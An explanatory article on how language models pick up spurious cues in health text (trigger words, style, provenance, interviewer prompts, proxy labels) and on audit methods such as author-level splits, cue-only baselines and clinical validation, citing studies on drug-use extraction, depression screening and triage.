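# How language models rely on spurious cues in health text, and how to test for it

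## What a model learns from health text, and when a cue is spurious

Health text includes clinicians' notes, transcripts of clinical interviews, patients' messages to their doctors, and posts about health on public forums. Hospitals and researchers use language models, which are programs fitted to large amounts of text, to sort this material and extract facts from it. A model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by responding to a single word, the layout of a particular hospital's notes, or a question that interviewers ask mainly when people already seem unwell. A *spurious cue* is a feature of the text that is associated with the correct answer in the data at hand but does not bear on the medical question. A *shortcut* is a model's learned decision rule that uses a spurious cue in place of the relevant evidence.

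Much of the research concerns three tasks: extracting facts from notes, screening for depression, and triage, which means deciding which patient needs attention soonest. For extraction, *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Social History Annotation Corpus, which holds 4,405 passages about how patients live. Models read such passages and sorted each patient's drug use into one of three categories: current, past, and absent or unknown. For depression screening, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) uses three collections of interviews. In one of them, DAIC-WOZ, 189 people filled in a depression questionnaire and talked with Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. For triage, *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels of urgency for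 messages in a doctor's inbox. Bad shortness of breath today is level 1, a cough that has come and gone for a month is level 4, and a question about where to get a COVID test is level 6.

### From text to answer

A *trained classifier* is a model that developers fit on labelled examples so that it assigns each text to one of a few fixed classes. The label is the answer that someone has already attached to the example. For each text $x$ the model computes a score $f(x)$, where a positive score means, say, "depressed" and a negative one "not depressed". With the label $y$ written as +1 or −1, the usual measure of error is the log-loss:

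$$\log\left(1+e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

The product $y f(x)$, known as the margin, is large when the model is right and confident. The loss is about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 5 at a margin of −5, which is a confident mistake. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss. The loss formula contains nothing about depression, so the model comes to rely on the word "therapy", or on a hospital's letterhead, if that lowers the loss.

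A *large language model* (LLM) can do the same job without this fitting, because it takes instructions and gives answers in words. Gatto and colleagues prompt the model to act as a triage nurse. They define the six levels, present two patients' messages and ask whether the new one is more urgent, and the model must answer yes or no. They ask twice, with the messages in either order, because the order alone can change the answer. A prompt that gives instructions without examples is called "zero-shot", and adding a few worked examples makes it "in-context learning". Developers can also fine-tune the LLM, which means continuing its training on labelled cases. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of MedGemma-27B, a medical LLM, from 76% to 88% on pairs of Reddit messages. Fine-tuning also exposes the model to whatever cues happen to go with urgency in the training pairs.

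Prompting does not remove the problem, because an LLM carries associations from its original training text. The 2025 study of social-history notes found that mentions of alcohol or smoking led models to report drug use that the notes did not record. Gatto and colleagues evidently expected something similar with tone, since they warn the model in their prompt that some patients write more urgently than their condition warrants, and tell it to judge the medical content. Researchers still need to test separately whether a model follows such a warning.

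### An invented example: alcohol and drug use

In a made-up example, a clinic has 1,000 notes, and 500 of them record drug use. Alcohol is mentioned in 400 of those 500 notes and in 100 of the other 500. The rule "alcohol means drug use" correctly classifies the 400 notes that mention both and the 400 that mention neither, so it is 80% accurate.

Accuracy does not show which mistakes a rule makes. *Precision* is the share of flagged notes that really record drug use, here 400 of 500. *Recall* is the share of drug-use notes that the rule flags, also 400 of 500. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the invented clinic, all these measures equal 0.80. Real results are more uneven. On test interviews from E-DAIC, an extension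 of DAIC-WOZ, one of Watawana and colleagues' models had an F1 of 0.62 for the comparison group and 0.17 for depressed participants, so its macro-F1 was 0.40.

Now take the rule to a second invented clinic, where staff ask nearly everyone about drinking and write the answer down.

| | First clinic: alcohol mentioned | First clinic: not mentioned | Second clinic: alcohol mentioned | Second clinic: not mentioned |
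|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use recorded | 400 | 100 | 450 | 50 |
| No drug use recorded | 100 | 400 | 450 | 50 |

Accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. It would be 50% whenever notes mention alcohol equally often for drug users and other patients, because the rule then flags the same share of both groups. Macro-F1 drops to about 0.40, but recall for drug use rises from 80% to 90%, so a manager who watched only recall would think the rule had improved. A difference like this between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on is called a *distribution shift*. Here, the two clinics have the same share of patients who use drugs and differ only in how often their notes mention alcohol.

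### Why training finds such rules, and ordinary tests miss them

One reason a model learns the cue is that it can help predict the label. If some notes at the first clinic mention drugs only in obscure abbreviations, mentions of alcohol add information about the label there, and the best possible predictor for that clinic would use them. But training can favour a shortcut even when it adds no information, as *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed in a constructed example.

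In one experiment, each example was a list of 300 numbers. One number equalled the label exactly, another was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. A simple linear model trained on 1,000 of these examples got all of them right. When the researchers changed the data so that the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, even though one number still equalled the label exactly.

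This happens because many sets of weights separate the two classes, and gradient descent on log-loss moves a linear model toward the set that achieves the required margins with the smallest weights. A small weight on the large number adds as much margin as a weight ten times bigger on the perfect one. The large number points the wrong way on roughly 100 examples, and the model handles those by memorising their noise, which is useless on new data. This is a toy example, and words have no scale factor, but Puli and colleagues chose the factor to imitate the observation that real networks tend to learn shortcut features first. The nearest equivalent in a clinical note is probably a keyword, which is much easier to detect than the meaning of a paragraph.

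Developers normally test a model on a random sample of the collection that they held back from training. The alcohol rule will again score about 80% on 200 notes held back from the first invented clinic, because those notes have the same pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped scattered failures of this kind under one name, gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could sort them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules would score equally well on a test set from the same source. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Gathering more data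 does not fix this by itself, because a systematic pattern remains however many examples are added.

Synthetic data can make reliance on spurious cues harder to notice. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes small classifiers for patient messages that clearly beat a prompted model, whose macro-F1 on urgency was only 0.295. But one small LLM wrote both the messages and their labels for the training and test sets. If that LLM tended to use certain phrases in messages labeled urgent, a classifier could raise its test score by relying on those phrases instead of recognizing urgency.

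### Association, use and relevance

People who discuss spurious cues often conflate three questions, even though a yes to one does not answer the others: whether the cue correlates with the label in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether it is medically irrelevant.

A cue is associated with a label if the label is more or less common among texts with the cue than among texts in general. At the first invented clinic, the probability of drug use is 0.8 when the note mentions alcohol and 0.5 overall. Researchers often express the strength of an association as an odds ratio. The odds of drug use are 4 to 1 when the note mentions alcohol and 1 to 4 when it does not, so the odds ratio is 16.

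Finding out whether a model uses a cue requires an experiment on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start with the word "never" in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. "Never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this does not show whether a given model relies on the word. They removed suspected cues from the sentences while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. BERT, a small and widely used language model, relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs, relied on six, and did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used. In sentiment classification, they found no cues that the models relied on. A strong association is therefore a good reason to test a model, but does not show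 that the model uses the cue. Conversely, a prompted LLM may use a cue from its original training in a clinic whose own notes show no such pattern.

Experiments are needed because a model's answer doesn't show how the model reached it. This problem can be called *hidden reasoning*, though the term doesn't imply any intention to conceal. If a note mentions both heavy drinking and heroin, the answer "current drug use" is correct whichever of the two the model relied on. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to run a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The experimenters had assumed that success at the task meant doing it as a human would, and it is easy to assume the same of a model that labels notes as a doctor would. An LLM can write out its reasons, which provides more text to examine,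 but that text may not describe how it reached the answer either.

Whether a cue is relevant is a judgement about the medical question, and no count or experiment on the model can settle it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". In 44% of the papers, researchers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it does harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it (a paper could count under several headings). Only 4% used the textbook meaning, a correlation without a causal link. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends at least as much on the model's purpose as on the data.

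Whether a cue in health text is spurious depends a good deal on the model's purpose. A mention of alcohol is irrelevant when the task is to extract what a note records about drugs, but it could be legitimate evidence if a clinic wanted to estimate which patients might have an unrecorded drug problem. Defining spurious cues as those that fail on new data is also too narrow for medicine, because a cue that every hospital happens to share would still work at a new hospital even though it has no bearing on the patient.

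### The kinds of cue

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts cues by their form in the text into three classes, with seven types in all. *Occurrence* covers a single term, any of a set of synonyms, or any word from a category such as city names. *Style* covers a formal or casual register and a particular author's style. *Concept* covers the presence of a topic, and an opinion about one topic that correlates with the opinion being predicted, as when beers rated highly for aroma are also rated highly for mouthfeel.

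To test them, the researchers planted each type in public reviews and emotion-labelled comments. They inserted "honestly" into every five-star restaurant review, three quarters of the four-star ones, and so on down to none of the one-star ones, then reversed the pattern in a second test set. BERT's macro-F1 was 0.63 with the familiar pattern and 0.31 with the reversed one. When formality replaced "honestly" as the cue, BERT fell from 0.61 to 0.40 and Llama3-8B, a much larger model, from 0.65 to 0.40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. With "honestly" in the restaurant reviews, Llama2-13B fell from 0.72 to 0.16 while the smaller Llama2-7B barely changed, but on the emotion data the smaller model lost more. The planted cues were far stronger than most natural ones, and these models date from 2018 to 2024, so the figures show what kinds of cue a model can exploit rather than how often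 current models do.

In health text, asking where a cue comes from is more useful because its source suggests whom to consult and what to change.

- **Trigger words** are terms that tend to accompany a condition without establishing it, as alcohol does in the invented clinic.
- **Writing style** includes formality, spelling, length and an urgent or calm tone.
- **Provenance** is where a text comes from: the hospital, service, platform or writer. The best-known case involves images. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise hospitals from chest X-rays, partly by a metal token that staff place in the picture, and could then lean on how common pneumonia was at each. Note templates offer a text model the same opportunity.
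- **The other speaker's words** matter in interviews. Watawana and colleagues found models that concentrated on a few of the interviewer's prompts, among them the question whether the participant still goes to therapy.
- **Demographic markers** reveal gender, age, ethnicity and the like. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, swapped a single gender word and asked an LLM about 16 diseases. Its answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Even where a disease is commoner in one sex, the task was to say whether the record documents it, and the record had not changed.

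These kinds overlap. For example, a hospital's template is a provenance cue, but it appears in the text as headings and style. Demographic information is especially hard to confine to one place. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that still inferred gender from the names of women's colleges after applicants' names were removed.

### When a superficial feature is a symptom

Whether a feature is spurious doesn't depend only on whether it belongs to a text's form or its content. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show why with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the correct label, among texts that have both the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among texts that have neither.

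In the sentence "Patient denies drug use", replacing "denies" with "reports" flips the correct answer, so the word's necessity is high. Its sufficiency is low, since a patient may deny chest pain and still use heroin. In the extraction task, a mention of alcohol has necessity and sufficiency close to zero. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature "spurious", but a model should ignore alcohol in this task, whereas it must use "denies" and combine it with what follows. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about negation from a model's internal representation, its performance fell badly.

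Illness can also change the form of language itself. *Relationship between grammar and schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis with 2,960 participants, found a large deficit in producing and understanding syntax, 0.86 standard deviations overall. In *Pause characteristics of sentence production in Parkinson’s disease*, patients averaged 1.9 pauses against 1.4 for healthy people of similar age, and their pauses lasted longer. A model that responds to broken syntax or halting rhythm may be responding to the disease. (Pauses reach a text model only if the transcript marks them.)

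The word "I" is the hardest cue to judge. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of earlier reviews, describes a weak but well-replicated tendency of people with depression to use more first-person singular pronouns. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, observed it when students recalled negative memories. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no such link among Korean speakers, but all of them already had a bipolar diagnosis, and Korean often omits the pronoun. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, a study of young people seeking help by chat, "I" was associated with psychiatric symptoms but was also more frequent among female users than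 male ones. A classifier that counts pronouns could therefore be detecting depression, gender or both. Finding out which would require comparing depressed and healthy people of the same gender who speak the same language.

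## Checking what the labels really record

Most collections of social media posts contain no clinical assessments, so researchers comparing depressed people with healthy ones use a *proxy label*, which is based on behaviour, such as posting in a depression forum, instead of a diagnosis. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the behaviour. Whether it also learns anything about the illness depends on how closely the two are correlated. An ordinary test score doesn't show whether the model has learned about the illness, because the test labels are based on the same behaviour.

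An audit therefore starts with the labels. For each one, the auditor needs to know who or what assigned it, when and on what evidence, and whether it describes one post or a whole person. The same questions apply to clinical notes, where practice differs between hospitals, but mental-health detection from social media is the clearest case, partly because many studies share a few collections. A labelling problem in one collection affects every model built on it. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) covers 310 papers from 2019 to 2024. Only 59 of them collected and annotated new data, and most used collections released for research competitions.

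### What each kind of label teaches

The most common proxy is the self-reported diagnosis. A program searches for sentences such as "I have been diagnosed with depression", someone checks that the matches are genuine, and every post by those users is labelled as written by a depressed person. A model can do well on such data by detecting mentions of diagnosis and medication. Developers often delete the posts that contain the disclosure, but people who announce a diagnosis publicly still differ from people who keep theirs private.

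In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) re-examined a widely used Twitter dataset of 477 users who had disclosed depression and 872 controls. The depressed group had a surplus of fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group had an unusual number of daily horoscopes. The fan accounts had some connection to the subject, since fans were discussing the mental health of young celebrities. The horoscopes had no clear clinical explanation, but a classifier can still use them to tell the groups apart.

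Forum membership is a looser label. Researchers treat everyone who posts in a community about a disorder as having it, though relatives and clinicians post there too. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) studied such communities on Weibo, a Chinese platform, and used a language model to look for explicit evidence of the disorder, such as a stated diagnosis or a prescription. Only 19.4% of users in the depression communities and 8.9% in the autism communities had posted any. The others may well have the disorder without saying so, but their membership doesn't show it. For autism and ADHD, the researchers also accepted reports by family members, so a user labelled "autism" may be the mother of an autistic child.

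People also write differently inside such a forum. In community posts by Weibo users who had disclosed depression, the share of negative-emotion words was 2.5 percentage points higher than in controls' posts. On personal timelines, it was only 1.1 points higher. A model trained on the community posts would have a much weaker signal to use elsewhere.

Labels made from keywords are circular. If a program marks a post as distressed because it contains "anxiety", a model that looks for "anxiety" will score perfectly on a test set that the same program labelled. Keywords can distort the control group as well. Jin and colleagues found their controls by searching for 20 everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping", so a classifier could learn to treat talk of breakfast as a sign of health.

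### Testing proxy labels on diagnosed patients

The most direct test of a proxy label is to try the resulting model on people whom clinicians have examined. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, did this for schizophrenia. They built three training sets from Twitter:

- 861 followers of a support organisation's account, on the assumption that followers have the illness;
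- 412 users who had stated that they had a diagnosis;
- 153 users whose statements two psychiatrists had read in context and judged genuine.

Each set had its own controls with similar posting habits. The researchers trained a fourth model on the Facebook and Twitter archives of diagnosed patients and screened healthy volunteers. They tested all four models on the same 29 people (20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers), whose posts had not been used in training.

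Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Source of training labels | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
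| Stated diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Stated diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model trained on the label with the best internal results did worst when tested on patients and healthy volunteers. Its AUC of 0.20 is well below chance, which means it usually ranked the volunteers as more likely to be ill than the patients. Its strongest signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "help" and "illness", words people use when they campaign or when they offer or seek support. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about being "mentally ill" for using a phone in day mode. It also missed a patient who swore a lot, because it had learned to associate swearing with the controls in its training data. The researchers had excluded anyone who mentioned schizophrenia from those controls, which probably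 made illness vocabulary more useful for telling the two groups apart.

This is strong evidence that the proxy-trained models failed on these patients, but weaker evidence about why. The proxy sets consisted of public tweets, whereas 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were largely private. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language of the two platforms was equivalent, because a comparison of average word meanings among patients gave a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. But by much the same measure, the tweets of users who stated a diagnosis were also 0.98 similar to the patients' posts, and the model trained on those tweets still failed. The measure therefore seems too coarse to rule out that the platform affected the results. The patient-trained model also had an advantage, since its training data came from people recruited in the same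 way as the test group.

### Separating the platform from the label

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers across several platforms and found that performance dropped substantially when a classifier was moved from one to another. They also found confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate performance. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022), which proposes symptom-based models, cites their work on artefacts of time and topic. For example, if the depressed users' posts come from different months than the controls' posts, a classifier can separate the two groups by what was in the news. Few studies would reveal the loss from changing platforms, since only eight studies in a research review described in Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models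 used for detecting depression on social media* combined data from several platforms.

Studies that compare platforms usually compare different people too. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by studying 120 American adults who shared both their Facebook posts and their text messages. The participants also completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The models were trained on other people's Facebook posts to predict answers to psychological surveys, so the training labels did not depend on public disclosure or forum membership.

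The participants wrote about leisure and good news on Facebook, and used text messages more for plans and replies. Even so, a word-based model's estimates of depression had a correlation with the questionnaire of 0.36 on Facebook posts and 0.29 on text messages. For a model based on RoBERTa, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.08. Neither drop was statistically significant, though estimates of age and gender were significantly worse on text messages.

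The word-based model's predictions appear to have carried over, but the study is too small to tell whether the other model's did. With 120 people, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.26, so the model may have failed completely. The word-based result still shows that a model whose labels come from questionnaires can work after a change of platform. That makes the proxy labels a more likely cause of Ernala and colleagues' result, although the two studies concern different conditions and people.

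### Old diagnoses attached to new posts

Researchers often treat a diagnosis label as permanent, even though the diagnosis was made at a particular time. Harrigian and Dredze retrieved later tweets, up to 2021, by users in their collection and divided the data into three periods. For a sample of users, a reader then looked at the tweets from a given period that had most raised the classifier's estimate of depression, up to 30 per person. The reader judged whether these tweets showed evidence of depression, mainly by the standard diagnostic criteria.

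In the depressed group, about 76% of people showed strong evidence of depression in 2012–2015, 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. About 4% of the controls also showed strong evidence of depression in the first period. This is a risk of drawing controls at random from Twitter users, since some of them will be depressed.

A classifier that detected current depression should have done much worse as this evidence faded. But when the researchers trained and tested a classifier within each period, the AUC was 0.71, then 0.66, then 0.68. The reader may have missed some evidence, because 30 tweets are a small sample and agreement with two other readers was only fair to moderate. More worryingly, the classifier may have relied on lasting characteristics of people who disclose a diagnosis. Many of these users quarrelled with others online and wrote openly about sex, drugs or family conflict. A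 classifier that responded to such habits would still identify the same people after they had recovered.

### One writer in both training and test data

A model can also learn to recognise a particular person. Suppose that a woman in a depression forum mentions her greyhound in most of her posts. If developers put a random 80% of all posts into the training set and the rest into the test set, some of hers will probably land in each. The model can then learn that "greyhound" indicates depression, and the test will seem to confirm it. An author with $n$ posts appears on both sides with probability

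$$1 - 0.8^n - 0.2^n$$

which is 32% for two posts, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

The remedy is to put all of an author's posts in either the training set or the test set, as Harrigian and Dredze did. This requires knowing which posts share an author. In *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026) kept no usernames, to protect privacy, so they could neither split their data by author nor estimate how much the overlap had inflated their scores. Replacing each username with a random code would have made the split possible without keeping the names.

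### Controls from a forum with another style

The same study shows unusually clearly how the choice of control group can affect a model's score. Narcissistic personality disorder involves grandiosity, a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Two psychiatrists labelled 966 posts from r/Narcissism, a forum on Reddit, and found 185 whose authors showed traits of the disorder, claimed to have them or reported a diagnosis. The best models had F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 when the controls were posts from three other forums, where people share philosophical reflections, passing thoughts or feelings of being an impostor. The best F1 fell to 0.89 when the controls were other posts from r/Narcissism.

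The researchers inspected a simpler word-based model to see which words mattered. In comparisons with other forums, 8 of its 20 strongest signs of the disorder were diagnostic keywords. Within r/Narcissism, only 1 of the 20 was, and the useful words included "afraid", "hurt" and "aware". The simpler model had an F1 of 0.67 within the forum, so the best model, which reached 0.89, may have relied on different cues.

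Deleting keywords was less revealing. When the researchers removed "narcissism", "disorder" and related terms and retrained the models, F1 fell by an average of 3.6% for the word-based model and by less than 2% for two stronger ones. The original models may still have depended heavily on the forum's vocabulary, because two forums differ in many ways and a model retrained without one cue can use another. Taking both classes from one forum removes most of these differences at once.

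Even the score of 0.89 is hard to interpret. In 301 of the 966 posts, the author described someone else with narcissistic traits, such as a relative, and nearly all of these posts counted as controls. A model could therefore do well by distinguishing people who write about themselves from people who write about someone else. Of the 185 positive posts, 123 were labeled as written by people who claim to have the traits, so the model may partly detect self-description. The test set also contained only 74 posts.

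### Comparing human and automatic labels

Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, tries to measure how the source of the labels changes which features are useful for deciding whether a short post expresses stress. People labelled two of the four collections, one of 715 Reddit posts and one of 2,863 tweets. Automatic rules labelled the other two. They marked 6,218 tweets as stressed or not by whether the author had reported a mental-health diagnosis, and labelled 3,110 Reddit posts by community and keywords.

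Hassan gives simple linear classifiers three sets of features, which the paper calls channels:

- The *word* channel contains 500 sequences of three to five characters, which capture words and parts of words.
- The *grammar* channel contains six numbers. Five come from parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and one measures the use of absolutist words such as "always".
- The *style* channel contains 154 measures, including readability, sentence rhythm, punctuation and negation. Of these, 110 count words from categories such as emotion, so this channel also contains information about vocabulary.

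The macro-F1 scores were:

| Features | Reddit, human labels | Twitter, human labels | Reddit, automatic labels | Twitter, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.634 | 0.661 | 0.611 | 0.522 |
| Grammar | 0.561 | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.463 |
| Style | 0.739 | 0.701 | 0.681 | 0.504 |
| Style and words | 0.679 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.567 |
| Style and grammar | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.455 |

Adding word features to style features lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.072 on human labels (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.092) but raised it by an average of 0.020 on automatic labels. Hassan attributes the difference to human readers responding to how a person writes, whereas automatic labels correlate with particular topics and words. But the average for automatic labels combines a rise of 0.063 on Twitter with a fall of 0.023 on Reddit. Adding word features therefore lowered macro-F1 on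 the automatically labelled Reddit posts too, though by less than on the human-labelled collections.

To summarise the contrast in one number, Hassan borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Let $M_h(X)$ be the macro-F1 of feature set $X$ on human labels, $M_a(X)$ its macro-F1 on automatic labels, and $A$ the word channel. The "degree of divergence" is

$$[M_h(X) - M_h(A)] - [M_a(X) - M_a(A)]$$

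The first bracket is the advantage of $X$ over words on human labels, and the second is the same advantage on automatic labels. If one collection is harder for both feature sets by the same amount, the subtraction cancels that out. For style and grammar on Twitter, the calculation is

$$(0.690 - 0.661) - (0.455 - 0.522) = 0.029 + 0.067 = 0.096$$

Style and grammar scored 0.029 higher than words when people assigned the labels and 0.067 lower when the rule did, a difference of 0.096 (95% interval 0.066 to 0.125). Platform can't explain this difference, because all the posts are tweets. Across all four collections, the difference is 0.037. But on the two Reddit collections alone, the same calculation gives (0.690 − 0.634) − (0.689 − 0.611) = −0.022. Using style without grammar changes the Reddit result to +0.035. The evidence for a general effect is much less consistent than the Twitter result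 suggests.

The two significance tests also give different results for the figure of 0.037. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the posts, gives p = 0.003. A permutation test, which Hassan uses to check whether the ranking of the channels could result from how they were designed, gives p = 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hassan relies on the bootstrap for the size of the effect and treats the permutation test as a conservative check. But the bootstrap mainly shows that the result is stable for posts from these four collections. The claim is about human and automatic labels in general, and there are only two collections of each kind, so the permutation test is probably the better guide to how confident to be.

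Hassan also altered the texts to find out whether the style channel depends on content words. One version kept only the parts of speech, and another scrambled their order, which should have destroyed any information in sentence structure. On the human-labelled Reddit posts, the style channel's macro-F1 was 0.739 on the original text, 0.734 with parts of speech only and 0.742 after scrambling. Content words seem to hardly matter there, but the classifier evidently didn't need sentence structure either. It may have used the proportions of different parts of speech, which survive scrambling. The human-labelled tweets fit Hassan's account better, with 0.701 on the original text, 0.666 with parts of speech only and 0.621 after scrambling.

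The gap on Twitter may also have simpler explanations. Hassan removed stress keywords from the human-labelled tweets, which may have made the word channel less useful there. The automatic labels apply to authors rather than individual tweets, so a tweet about lunch is labelled as stressed if its author once reported a diagnosis. On these tweets, the word channel correctly classified an average of 53% of each class, compared with 50% for guessing. The automatic labels may be too noisy to show reliably which kind of feature works better.

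Noisy labels also distort an LLM's test scores when developers have not trained it on those labels. Llama-3-8B, prompted with three examples, had a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the human-labelled tweets and 0.52 on the automatically labelled ones. A developer with only the automatic labels might have rejected a model that agreed fairly well with human readers.

### Checks to run

Tracing and reading the labels costs little, so it makes sense to do that before retraining anything.

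| Check | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Trace each label to its source, its date and the post or person it describes | If the label describes a person but the model classifies single posts, many posts probably have the wrong label. If keywords produced the label, a high score may only mean that the model found the keywords. |
| Have clinicians read a sample of both classes without seeing the labels | Positive cases without signs of illness, and controls with them, give a rough idea of the error rate. Missing signs do not prove that a person is well. |
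| Split the data by author and retrain | A clear drop from the score on a random split suggests that the model had recognised individual writers. |
| Delete disclosures and diagnostic terms, then retrain | A large drop means that the model relied on talk about illness. A small drop does not clear the model, because it may have switched to other cues from the same forum. |
| Take controls from the same forum and retrain | A large drop suggests that the model had been telling forums apart. If the score holds, the auditor still has to check whether the controls write about themselves or about other people. |
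| Compare results by time since diagnosis | If signs of illness fade but the score stays the same, the model may rely on lasting traits of the people who disclosed. |
| Have people and the automatic rule label the same posts | If different features become useful, the source of the label is responsible, since the posts are identical. |
| Test on clinically assessed people from the intended population | An AUC near 0.5 means that the model is no use for them, whatever its internal score. Repeating the test on the platform used for training helps to separate a bad label from a change of platform. |

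The clinical test is the most informative and the hardest to arrange. A small group can expose a failure as large as the one Ernala and colleagues found, but it cannot show that a model is safe. With nine healthy volunteers, one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points.

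## Training a model on the part of the text that should not be enough

Even when the labels are sound, other parts of the text can give them away. One way to check is to build a *cue-only baseline*, a model that gets only the part of the input that should not be enough to answer. There are four steps:

1. Choose a part of the text that should not settle the question by itself, such as the interviewer's words in a depression interview.
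2. Train a model on that part alone, with the usual labels.
3. Train the same kind of model on the relevant part, such as the participant's answers, and test both models on the same people.
4. Work out the score from guessing, or from giving everyone the commonest label.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but skipping it can lead to the wrong conclusion. *NLI4CT* (2023) introduced a dataset in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a clinical trial report. A model that saw only the statements had an F1 of 0.626, and the best model with the relevant evidence had 0.667. Always giving the most common answer scores 0.66, so neither model had learned much. Without that comparison, the statements alone would seem to supply nearly all the information.

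### The interviewer's half of the conversation

Depression interviews are the best-studied case in health text, and most of the work uses DAIC-WOZ, the interviews with Ellie. The participants were US veterans and members of the public from around Los Angeles. Before the interview, they rated how often eight symptoms had bothered them in the past two weeks, using the PHQ-8, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more counts as depressed, and 57 of the 189 participants reached it. The score measures symptoms, unlike forum membership, but it is not a clinician's diagnosis.

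Ellie's operator chose from 191 fixed prompts, which ranged from general questions to "uh huh" and "that's great". The designers wanted every participant to have much the same interview. In the interviews used for training, Ellie's vocabulary was 232 words, compared with 5,858 for the participants.

Several research groups had added Ellie's prompts to their models' input, arguing that the prompts gave context for the answers, and these models tended to score higher. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts were giving away the label. They trained Longformer, a BERT-like model that can process long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links interviews to the words they contain. They trained each model once on the participants' words and once on Ellie's, using 107 interviews, and reported macro-F1 on another 35.

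| Input | Longformer | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's words | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Ellie's words | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Both, by vote | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The vote counted a person as depressed only if the participant model and the Ellie model both did. The resulting macro-F1 of 0.90 was the highest anyone had reported for this dataset from text alone. For comparison, calling all 35 people healthy gives 0.40, and tossing a coin gives about 0.49.

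### Finding the questions that gave the answer away

The GCN assigns each word and each interview a probability of belonging to the depressed group. Burdisso and colleagues plotted where the words with a probability above one half occurred in each interview. These words were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they were concentrated in a narrow stretch after the midpoint, where she asks about past mental health problems.

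Burdisso and colleagues then checked this with the other architecture, a Longformer. It scored 0.84 when trained on the second half of Ellie's words, the same as when trained on all of them, but only 0.60 when trained on the first half. The difference was smaller for the participants' words, with 0.67 for the first half and 0.73 for the second.

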